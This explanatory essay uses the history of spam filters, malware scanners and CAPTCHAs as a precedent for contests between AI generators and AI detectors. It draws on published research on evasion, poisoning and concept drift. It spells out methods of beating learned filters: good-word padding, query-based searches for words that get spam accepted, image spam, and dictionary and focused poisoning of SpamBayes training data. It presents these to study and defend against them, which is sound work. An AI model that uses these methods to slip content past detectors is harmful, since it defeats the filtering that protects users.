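# Spam filters, malware detectors and CAPTCHAs as precedents for contests between AI generators and AI detectors

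## Detectors, adaptive attackers and how to judge who is winning

Spam filters, malware scanners and CAPTCHAs are all detectors, programs that sort items into wanted and unwanted. A spam filter separates the email a recipient wants from unsolicited bulk messages. A malware scanner looks for files that would damage a computer or let a stranger control it. A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading distorted letters, that a website uses to tell people from automated programs, or bots. All three have faced decades of adaptive attackers, who watch how a detector behaves and change what they send. AI systems that generate text, images and code now face AI systems that try to detect their output, and the older contests are the longest record of how such a contest goes.

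*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes one exchange between spammers and filter makers. Spam filters of the early 2000s read the text of a message, so in 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached pictures. Filter makers responded with fingerprints of known spam pictures and software that reads text in images. Spammers then covered the pictures with random visual noise, much like the noise in CAPTCHAs, and developers trained new detectors on the pictures' visual properties. This repeated adjustment by both sides is called co-adaptation. Image spam declined, but spammers moved on to other tricks, so whether the filters won that round depends on what one counts.

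### From features to a decision

A learned detector works out from labelled examples which properties of an item, its features, go with which class. SpamBayes, a free spam filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used as a test case, shows the steps. Its features are essentially the words in a message. Someone supplies a training set of spam and of ham, the field's name for legitimate email, and the program gives every word a score:

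score of a word = share of spam containing it ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of ham containing it)

A word that occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of ham scores 0.20 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.95. A word equally common in both scores 0.5. A word seen only once, in a spam message, would score 1 on almost no evidence, so SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value. To classify a new message, it combines the word scores furthest from 0.5 into a single number between 0 and 1. By default it labels the message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

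The person running the filter can move those cut-offs, which are called thresholds. Lowering a spam threshold catches more spam but also rejects more legitimate mail. A false positive is a legitimate item that the detector rejects, and a false negative is an unwanted item that it accepts. The two errors rarely do equal harm. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, pointed out that a spam message in the inbox causes slight irritation, while a filter that deletes an important letter may do serious damage without anyone noticing. Fawcett also cites Ken Schneider of the filtering company BrightMail, who thought losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users go back to reading their spam folders.

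The costs determine where the threshold should be. Suppose the score is an accurate probability p that a message is spam. Rejecting the message carries an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and accepting it an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. Rejection is therefore the cheaper choice only when

p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

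If losing a legitimate email is ten times as bad as letting a spam message into the inbox, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Fawcett mentions an early filter with a threshold of 0.999, which by this arithmetic treats one lost email as being as bad as 999 spam messages in the inbox. In Fawcett's view, only the user knows the right ratio, and it differs between users. It also differs between types of detector, since a malware scanner that misses one malicious file may expose a whole company network.

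### Why a small error rate can mean mostly false alarms

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on both its error rates and the base rate, which is the share of unwanted items in everything it examines. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 100 files out of 1,000,000 are malicious, it catches 99 of them and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless files. Roughly one alarm in eleven is real.

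Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms and make about half of the alarms real, while raising the catch rate to 100% would add only one true alarm. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. His example was a small office that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions leaving traces in ten records each. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms, and the detector's catch rate hardly matters once that happens.

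Email differs because spam is common. Fawcett examined one user's mail and found that the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. Most of what a decent filter rejects at those levels really is spam, so the main problem with its false positives is the harm each one does. The changing share also complicates comparisons between filters, since one that performs better than another when 80% of mail is spam may perform worse at 40%.

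Researchers often choose performance measures that hide how many of a detector's alarms are false. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. They show that a detector with 99% detection and 1% false positives looks excellent on the standard curve that plots one rate against the other. But with one attack per hundred harmless items, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones.

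### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can beat a learned detector by evasion or poisoning. Evasion means altering an item so that a fixed detector accepts it. Poisoning means corrupting the data or user reports the detector learns from, so that it makes errors. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes the two by when they happen, with poisoning during training and evasion once the detector is in use.

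The distinction comes from a classification that a group at Berkeley developed. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sets it out in full. It sorts attacks by influence (whether the attacker affects what the detector learns or only what it examines), type of violation (whether the attack produces false negatives or false positives) and specificity (whether the attacker cares about one particular item or a broad class). Together, these give eight kinds of attack. The table gives examples of the first two distinctions, adapted from the paper's spam scenarios.

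| | Unwanted items get in | Legitimate items get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker changes only what the filter examines | A spammer disguises telltale words | A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and a flood of bounces and complaints buries the victim's real mail |
| Attacker changes what the filter learns | Harmless messages reuse the vocabulary of a coming campaign, so the filter learns to accept it | Spam full of ordinary vocabulary teaches the filter to reject ordinary mail |

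The attacks in the right-hand column can help a spammer, even though they may look like vandalism, because owners switch off a filter that rejects enough legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues caused errors on that scale by controlling a small fraction of the training messages.

Attackers also work under constraints. Barreno and colleagues note that a heavily disguised advertisement sells less, and that a spammer needs a way to learn whether the disguise worked. Biggio and Roli observe that a malware author has to keep the program's harmful function intact while changing its appearance. Poisoning works only if the defender trains on material the attacker supplied. Such limits give each side tradeoffs to weigh, which is why Barreno and colleagues and later theorists model the contest as a game.

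### Drift that an opponent causes

A detector becomes less accurate over time even if nobody attacks it. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) defines concept drift as a change over time in the statistical properties of data, which may be sudden, gradual or recurring. Fawcett found several kinds in spam from 2002 and 2003. The word "christmas" became much more common late in the year. In April 2003, a large amount of spam advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. These advertisements then largely disappeared, and the words specific to them soon became much less useful for identifying spam.

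Other changes in Fawcett's material came from spammers deliberately adapting to filters. Once filters checked subject lines and then message text for known phrases, spammers broke up words with stray punctuation and invisible formatting code, and padded their messages with common English. Fawcett attributes this to spammers' strong interest in making spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail, so each improvement in filtering gives them a reason to change what they send.

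In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) distinguish adversarial drift from other drift in three ways. Only the malicious items change, the change is always an attempt to make the detector fail, and its direction depends on the detector in use, because the attacker studies that detector first. A defender therefore has some control over future drift, since a different detector would provoke different changes.

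However, a falling catch rate does not prove that there is such an opponent. *TIF* (2025), a study of Android malware detectors, separates natural drift, as malware families come and go, from attacks that rely on knowledge of the detector. It found that natural drift alone was enough to disrupt standard methods. *ADAPT* (2025), also on malware, counts deliberate disguise among the ways malware keeps changing and treats that continual change as the main source of drift. Natural drift and deliberate evasion are hard to distinguish in field data.

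The usual remedy is to have experts label fresh samples and retrain the detector on them. This helps as long as some feature still separates the classes. Sethi and Kantardzic discuss a worse case, which earlier researchers named data nullification. The attacker learns enough about legitimate items to imitate them so closely that the two classes overlap. Retraining on the same features cannot fix this, so the defender has to find new ones. Sethi and Kantardzic advise preventing this outcome even if that makes ordinary evasion slightly easier.

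### When the score becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) turns this remark into a set of definitions. A regulator cannot directly observe its goal G, so it measures a proxy M and admits whatever scores at least some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection destroys the statistical link between M and G. This can happen without an opponent, because selecting for high scores also selects for measurement errors that raised the score. In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different goals causes the collapse.

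For a spam filter, G is whether the recipient wants the message, M is a score for how legitimate it looks, and c is the threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model writes the regulator's measure as

M = G + X

where X is anything that raises the score without serving the goal. Ordinary, innocent vocabulary is an example. The attacker sees which measure the regulator has chosen and then favours cases in which X and the attacker's own goal are high together. From then on, a threshold that selects for high M also selects for high X, and so lets in what the attacker wanted to send. The filter's arithmetic is unchanged, but innocent words no longer indicate an innocent message.

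*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the analysis to several interacting systems and lists five ways they fail. Two of them closely match the attacks on detectors. In "adversarial optimization", an opponent understands the victim's model well enough to pick the cases it handles badly, which is evasion. In "input spoofing and filtering", an opponent plants false evidence in the victim's training data or keeps true evidence out of it. This is a broader view of poisoning than usual because it includes hiding evidence, as when a seller corrupts a rating system by discouraging unhappy customers from leaving reviews.

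Attackers can target a detector's score only if they can find out how they are doing, and some criminals sell that information. INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a service that criminals used to check their programs against commercial antivirus products before distributing them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that US authorities seized its domain and three others on 27 May 2025, and that the seized sites also offered software for disguising malware. The U.S. Department of Justice described an earlier business of the same type in *Cyber-Criminal Residing in Latvia Convicted for Role in Operation of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you"*. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites evidence that malware developers also use legitimate public scanners, submitting early versions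 and revising them until no product raises an alarm. A catch rate measured on old malware will therefore overstate how well a scanner catches new malware, which may already have been tested against it.

### Four measures of winning

In actual contests, harm to the defender's side does not always benefit the attacker. A job offer lost in a spam folder, for example, hurts the applicant and earns the spammer nothing. To simplify their explanation, Barreno and colleagues assume that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker by a similar amount. Four measures separate these effects.

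Separability is how well a detector can tell the classes apart with the information it has. One measure is the share of spam it catches at a fixed false-positive rate. Researchers can measure separability on stored data, which is much easier than observing a live contest. More than half of the papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed relied on laboratory evaluation alone for at least some of their results.

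The attacker's cost per success is the attacker's total spending divided by the number of items that get through. An attacker who works for profit stops when this cost exceeds what a success earns. A defender can therefore deter commercial attackers with a detector that a determined opponent could still beat.

Harm delivered is the number of unwanted items that get through, multiplied by the damage each one does. It depends on the volume sent as much as on the detector. If a filter catches 99% of spam and attackers respond by sending a hundred times as much, users receive as much spam as they did without the filter.

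The burden on legitimate users includes false positives and the time they spend on puzzles, identity checks and searching the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues describe the extreme case of a filter that labels every message "unsure". It never marks a legitimate message as spam, but it saves its user no time.

Suppose a mail provider handles 5 million legitimate messages a day. Spammers send its users another 10 million, at a cost of $1,000, and the filter catches 98% of them. The spammers then learn to write messages that resemble ordinary mail, and the catch rate falls to 90%. The provider responds by making new senders verify a phone number. Spamming becomes so expensive that the spammers cut back to 1 million messages a day, at a cost of $2,000. Meanwhile, 10,000 legitimate messages a day fail because their senders cannot or will not verify a number.

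| Measure | Before | After | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability: spam caught at 0.1% false positives | 98% | 90% | Spammers |
| Attacker's cost per delivered message | 0.5 cents | 2 cents | Provider |
| Harm delivered: spam reaching inboxes each day | 200,000 | 100,000 | Provider |
| Burden: legitimate messages lost each day | 5,000 | about 15,000 | Nobody |

Someone who tested only the filter would conclude that the spammers had won, while the provider, counting the spam in its users' inboxes, would conclude the opposite. Even that count involves a judgement about harm, because it treats all spam as equally bad. If pill advertisements have disappeared but bank frauds remain, users may be losing more money than before.

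## Bayesian spam filters and the messages rewritten to pass them

The first spam filters used rules that people wrote by hand, such as rejecting any message that opens with "Dear Friend". In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described spending about six months on such rules. One of them, which looked only for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail. He found the last few per cent of spam very hard to catch, and stricter rules rejected more legitimate mail.

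Researchers already had an alternative in filters that learn from labelled examples, described in two 1998 papers, one by Mehran Sahami, David Heckerman and colleagues and the other by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin. Both used naive Bayes, which estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then multiplies together the evidence from all the words in a new message as though each occurred independently. In fact some words, such as "refinance" and "mortgage", tend to appear together, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. Pantel and Lin trained their filter on only 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages and ignored the headers, which record a message's sender and route. Graham gave these as two likely reasons why his own results were so different from theirs.

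Graham's filter started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others. It split them into tokens, meaning words and word-like strings, and included those in the headers and in the hidden code that formats a message. Each token got a score for how strongly it indicated spam, much as in SpamBayes, with adjustments that Graham found by trial and error. He counted every appearance in legitimate mail twice, to reduce false positives, and kept all scores between 0.01 and 0.99. For a new message, the filter took the fifteen tokens with scores furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

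message score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) ÷ [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

Graham's filter classified any message with a spam probability above 0.9 as spam. It used clues that he would never have written a rule for, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which indicated spam as strongly as any pornographic term. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and rejected no legitimate messages.

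### The message as the weak point

Graham thought filters like this could end spam. He argued that spammers could get around any other barrier but always had to deliver their message, so they couldn't get past software that recognised it. Disguising the words would only give the filter more evidence. A year later, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam score of 0.9848 and the misspelling "V1agra" 0.9998, because nobody writes the misspelling in ordinary mail.

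Graham (2002) argues in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that padding a message with innocent words would not help much either. The most innocent words are the names of the recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which differ for each person. Graham's own mail often mentioned the programming language Lisp, so the word worked almost like a password to his inbox.

A filter could let some spam through and still work, because Graham was counting on it to raise the spammer's cost per success. He cited a spammer who charged $22,000 to send a message to 250 million addresses. If filters cut the response by a factor of 100, the same mailing would be worth $220, which Graham doubted would cover its costs. Blander wording might get past a filter, but it would also sell less.

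Response rates to spam could be as low as 15 per million, and Graham worried that the people who responded would be the ones who never trained their filters. Spam would then stay profitable, and everyone else would keep receiving it. He urged AOL and Microsoft to supply filters already trained on mail from all their users. But a filter shared by millions of people is easier for spammers to study than millions of personal ones, and Graham had counted the variety of personal filters among the method's strengths.

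Spammers also found that the message could be very short. Graham had predicted a "spam of the future" with a line of plain text and a link to a website that made the sales pitch. By August 2003 he saw such messages regularly, and they made up most of the 0.3% of spam that his filter missed. In *Email Spam Filtering*, a review of the field, Cormack (2008) agrees that spam must carry some payload and that this can help a filter. But the payload may be only an odd phrase, such as "platypus race", that leads curious recipients to the spammer's page when they look it up.

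### How SpamBayes scores a message

The developers of SpamBayes began with Graham's formula and found that it was often certain when it was wrong. *Background Reading*, the project's history, describes a significant number of legitimate messages with scores close to 1 and spam with scores close to 0. The formula treats every token as independent evidence, so slightly more evidence on one side produces a nearly certain score. Gary Robinson, who ran a software company, proposed a different calculation and explained his reasoning in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. Nelson and colleagues give the equations as SpamBayes uses them.

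Suppose the training set contains 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages. One token occurs in 200 of the spam messages and 2 of the ham messages, so its raw score p is 0.200 ÷ 0.202, or about 0.990. Another occurs in 1 spam message and 100 ham messages, so its raw score is 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 0.010.

The next step, smoothing, reduces the influence of tokens that the filter has rarely seen:

f = (s × x + n × p) ÷ (s + n)

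In this formula, n is the number of training messages that contain the token, x is the score the filter gives a token that appears in no training message, and s is the weight given to x. With s = 0.45 and x = 0.5, the first token's score becomes 0.989 and the second's 0.012. Both scores barely change because many training messages contain those tokens. If a token has appeared only once, in a spam message, its score drops from 1 to about 0.84.

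To combine the scores, Robinson borrowed a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate experiments. The filter multiplies together the scores of the message's most telling tokens, takes the natural logarithm of the product and multiplies it by −2. If the scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result would follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per token. The filter can therefore work out the probability, H, that chance alone would produce a result at least this large. Tokens typical of ham have scores near 0, so a few of them make the product tiny and push H towards 0. The filter then repeats the calculation with 1 − f in place of f. This gives a second probability, S, which tokens typical of spam push towards 0. The message score is

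I = (1 + H − S) ÷ 2

A clear spam message has H near 1 and S near 0, so I is close to 1. For clear ham, I is close to 0.

Now take a message with five tokens of each kind from the example. H is about 0.0014 and S is about 0.0010, so I is 0.500. That is between the default thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9, so the filter classifies the message as "unsure". The evidence is very strong in both directions. Robinson's example is a message in which somebody forwards spam to a friend to discuss it.

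Graham's formula would give the same ten scores a result of 0.62. With a sixth spam token, the result would jump to 0.99 and the filter would reject the message, while Robinson's score would stay at 0.50. Tim Peters, who wrote the SpamBayes version, thought this was the main benefit. In *How low can you go?* (2003), he wrote that the method turned the older formula's "spectacular failures" into messages marked unsure. It did not make the filter more accurate overall. *spamprob combining* (Peters, 2002) reports an early trial on 20,000 ham and 14,000 spam messages, in which the method produced 3 false positives and 11 false negatives. The scheme it replaced produced 2 and 11, but only with a threshold that was very delicate to set.

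A spammer can do the same calculation. A message with five of the spam tokens needs 21 of the ham tokens to lower its score to 0.14, just low enough to reach the inbox. The difficulty for the spammer is finding out which words are ham tokens.

### Guessing the innocent words

In 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, tested whether adding random words to spam would get it past a filter. He distinguished passive attacks, in which the spammer gets no feedback from the filter, from active ones, in which the spammer learns which messages got through. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls that the passive attack failed. When he padded a short spam message with random words, only 0.04% of the altered copies reached the inbox.

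In the same year, Wittel and Wu had more success with common English words in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages from public collections and chose a two-line advertisement that it reliably caught. They then padded the advertisement with words from a dictionary, and later with words from a list of common ones, making 1,000 variants at each length of padding. The table shows how many of each 1,000 SpamBayes labelled spam, unsure and ham.

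| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming summarised this by saying that adding 50 common words was enough to get past SpamBayes. With 50 words, though, the filter marked almost every message as unsure and none as ham, so whether the messages got through depends on what a user's email program does with unsure mail. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, as 735 variants with 100 common words still passed as ham.

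A second filter, CRM114, which looks at sequences of words as well as single words, was tested on the same messages and caught every variant. Adding common words tended to raise its confidence that a message was spam. Wittel and Wu suggested that the added words might have contained sequences that CRM114 had learned to associate with spam.

Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information. As Graham-Cumming notes, most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers, so the experiment removed some of their best evidence. SpamBayes users discussed the experiment in a mailing-list thread titled *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. Meyer (2004) repeated the test and the filter did worse, passing 319 of 1,000 messages as ham after only 50 common words were added. But the advertisement in this version scored 0.928 without padding, barely above the spam threshold, whereas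 Wittel and Wu's had scored 1.0. Epler (2004) looked up a list of common English words in his filter's records and found that some were strong signs of spam and few were more than weak signs of ham.

Epler's check points to a limit of Wittel and Wu's experiment. Their filter was trained on public collections, so it lacked any one person's private vocabulary, which Graham had relied on for protection. Their result therefore applies best to filters shared by many people.

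Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied that kind of filter in 2005. They used messages that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's free email service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained on 500,000 of these and tested on 10,000 later ones. One of their filters used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which adjusts the weights of all the words together to separate the training examples as well as possible. Both filters give each word a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold. In naive Bayes the weight is

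weight of a word = log (share of spam containing it ÷ share of legitimate mail containing it)

A word typical of legitimate email has a negative weight, so each one that a spammer adds lowers the message's spam score. Lowd and Meek called this a good-word attack and measured it by how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam accepted.

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Adding common words worked, but took about 850 to 2,100 words per message. Spammers needed far fewer if they picked words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam, which anyone can estimate from public collections of text. With the best collection for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. News articles were the best collection against naive Bayes but the worst against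 maximum entropy, where 735 words were needed, so a spammer who did not know which filter a provider used could easily choose the wrong collection.

Lowd and Meek got these figures from filters set to reject 10% of legitimate mail. They attribute part of this apparent error to volunteers who mislabelled messages. Filters set to reject only 5% of legitimate mail were easier to beat.

### Learning a filter's weak points by testing it

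Feedback makes the attack far more efficient. Graham-Cumming's active test sent one user 10,000 padded messages, each containing a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone has opened the message. A second Bayesian filter, trained on those reports, identified a small set of words that would get a message through. A contributor to the online discussion *spam classification breaker* noted that the words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference there. Such words would do little against anyone else's filter, and Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical.

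Attacking a shared filter is worth the effort because one list of words works on every account that uses it. Lowd and Meek simulated an attacker who could send test messages and see how the filter labelled them. The attacker first found a message so close to the threshold that a single word could change its label, and then tried words on it. The simpler version of the attack stopped once it had found enough good words, while the more thorough version searched for the best ones. The table shows how many words each version needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

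| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

In ordinary use, the maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes at the same rate of false positives. But attackers with feedback could beat it more easily, because it gave some words very large negative weights. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with smaller weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights further would have made it less accurate against ordinary spam.

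In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek studied how many tests an attacker needs in general. Earlier theoretical work had assumed that the attacker knows the filter completely. In their model, the attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can only submit more messages and see whether they pass. The goal is to get the blocked message accepted with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any filter that adds up word weights, the attacker can find a version that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests grows only as a fixed power of the number of words, so it stays manageable even for a large vocabulary.

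In the proof, the attacker starts from the accepted message and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam. The attacker undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces any two changes with one where the message still passes. When neither step is possible, the number of remaining changes is less than twice the minimum. In Lowd and Meek's tests of the method on filters with more than 250,000 features, an attacker who knew only 1,000 English words did almost as well as one who knew 23,000.

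This is worthwhile only if the target is large enough. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter. Against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many.

Graham-Cumming considered the defence against active attacks trivial. An email program can refuse to load remote images, and a mail server can stop reporting which messages it has rejected. This works for a private organisation, but a free public service such as Hotmail cannot hide its filter's decisions from spammers, who could easily open their own accounts, send themselves test messages and look in the inbox.

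### Retraining and the rotation of tricks

Lowd and Meek considered several other defences, including random errors in the filter's answers, which an attacker can average out by sending more tests. They found only frequent retraining effective. To test it, they took the spam in half of their test messages and added good words to each message until it got through. They added these messages to the training data with extra weight, retrained the filters and attacked again with the other half.

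Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam under the attacks, and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had originally blocked without padding. The test did not include attackers who respond to retraining with a new list of words. Lowd and Meek assume, "and hope!", that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find a new list. Retraining on incoming mail also gives attackers a chance to corrupt the training data.

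Microsoft's experience with real spammers was similar. The company trained its first learned filter on mail that 20 people had labelled by hand, then left the filter unchanged for many months. Words like "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. Once filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add. Hotmail moved to retraining its filter on messages labelled by more than 100,000 volunteers a day.

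Spammers quickly dropped a trick that had stopped working, according to counts from Hotmail. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to the service hid its words by writing letters as numeric codes, which an email program displays as normal text. Legitimate senders rarely encode an ordinary letter this way, so the codes themselves were easy to detect. By 2004 the share had fallen to 0%. Meanwhile, the share that broke up words with invisible comments or formatting tags rose from 7% to 15%. There were many ways to do this, and some were hard to detect.

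Another comparison of spam from 2003 and 2004, which survives in conference notes on an Apache wiki, found that the average message used 1.73 tricks, up from 1.33. In 2004, one in ten messages contained links to respectable websites as padding, a trick absent the year before. According to the notes, spammers were putting more work into each message. If they were getting no more mail through than before, each delivered message would have taken more work.

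Researchers who worked on Hotmail's filters and on public filter trials doubted that all this made spam harder to catch. When they ran old and new filters on old and new email, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. Yet a filter trained on recent spam did much better than one trained on mail only a few weeks older, and spammers adapted to some techniques within a week of deployment, even though those techniques had worked well on years of stored messages. The researchers could not tell whether spam was becoming harder to catch or spammers were just rotating through their tricks.

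Rotation would explain both findings, because a trick becomes useful again once filters stop looking for it. Spammers could therefore keep changing their tricks without getting better at evading filters. Filter accuracy also did not collapse in the figures of the time. Graham's filter still caught over 99.7% of spam a year after his first essay, and Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, found that most Bayesian filters levelled off near that figure.

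Filters needed that accuracy because spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% by the mid-2000s. For every nine legitimate messages, that is a rise from one spam message to as many as 36, so a filter had to catch about 97% of spam just to bring the proportion in a user's inbox back to its 1998 level.

Word-breaking exploits the filter's first step, which is to divide a message into words. Some researchers tried to remove this weakness by using data compression. They built one compression model from spam and another from good mail, then classified each new message by which model compressed it better. Such filters read a stream of characters or bits, so broken words hardly affect them. They beat conventional learned filters in public trials, but their models are large and may contain pieces of real email, which makes them awkward to share between users.

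### Spam as pictures

Spammers can also send their words as a picture instead of text. Graham mentioned such spam in December 2002, several years before the large wave of it. A filter that read the whole message, including its hidden parts, could still classify it without the words of the sales pitch. In a talk on spammers' tricks, Graham-Cumming (2003) showed a message that contained only links to pictures on a website. POPFile could classify it because it read the website's name as a token. In Graham's filter, the code that displays a picture had a spam score like that of a pornographic term.

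Linking to a picture also used little of the spammer's bandwidth, since most recipients never opened the message and so never downloaded the picture. After many email providers blocked pictures hosted on websites, spammers began attaching them to the message. Once filter makers had fingerprints of known pictures, spammers added random noise and cut some pictures into pieces that the recipient's email program reassembled.

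The text around the picture got past systems that looked for copies of known spam because it was random, and past filters that had learned the vocabulary of spam because its words were harmless. Software that reads text in images was too slow for busy mail servers.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) dates the massive wave of image spam to 2006 and 2007. Detectors trained on the pictures' visual properties could accurately separate spam images from photographs and charts, but Biggio and colleagues consider it debatable whether these detectors caused the later decline in image spam. Pictures also took longer to generate than text and used more bandwidth, so spammers could send fewer of them.

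The obvious next move would have been to make spam images look more like ordinary ones. Biggio and colleagues point out that this would have required more colours and detail, and so larger files that cost even more to send. Image spam declined before spammers had tested the visual detectors in this way.

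## Poisoning the data that spam filters learn from

Frequent retraining was the best defence against spammers' changing tricks, but some of the mail a filter retrains on comes from the spammers themselves. A provider cannot solve this by training once on a clean collection, because spam keeps changing. *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes campaigns of fake bank messages whose source and content could change every hour. Google's system had to learn each change from a small number of examples, and it relied heavily on users to label them with the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. An attacker can send messages that end up in the training data of such a system, and can also open accounts to label messages.

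### Making ordinary words look like spam

Nelson and colleagues studied an attacker who can only send messages. They assumed that the attacker controls some of the mail the victim's filter trains on, and called this the contamination assumption. They imagined an organisation that runs SpamBayes for all its staff and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail they receive. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over the headers. The filter always learned the attack messages as spam, which is the correct label and the one a careful person sorting the mail by hand would choose.

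In a dictionary attack, each message contains a huge number of words from ordinary mail. When the filter learns these messages as spam, it raises the spam score of every word in them, which makes it more likely to classify legitimate messages containing those words as spam.

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the word "meeting" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the ham. Its spam score is about 0.09, a good sign of legitimate mail. If 101 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam training data, its score rises to 0.52 and it no longer helps distinguish spam from ham. The score of a technical term that occurs in 10 ham messages and no spam rises from 0.02 to 0.91. The scores of rare words change most because the filter has seen few legitimate messages that contain them. Graham had relied on such words to protect personal filters,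 but an attacker who sends the whole dictionary doesn't need to guess them.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 52,790 spam and 39,399 ham messages built around email from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam, and measured how it classified legitimate mail outside the training set. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When 101 attack messages containing the Usenet words were added, making up 1% of the enlarged training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping a filter with that error rate.

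The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that with 204 attack messages, or 2%, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set, and the dictionary attack 7 times as many. These figures imply that the average original message had fewer than 300 tokens and that each attack message was more than 300 times as long.

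A simple defence against such long messages is to limit the number of tokens a filter learns from any one message, as Mason (2008) proposed in *interesting paper*, a mailing-list post about the paper. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, an attacker would need about 10,000 messages instead of 101 to repeat every dictionary word as often. That is as many messages as the whole original training set contained.

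### Blocking one particular message

An attacker who wants to stop a specific message can send far fewer words. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client, so the contractor sends the client spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. Once the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, it may reject the bid. The researchers call this a focused attack.

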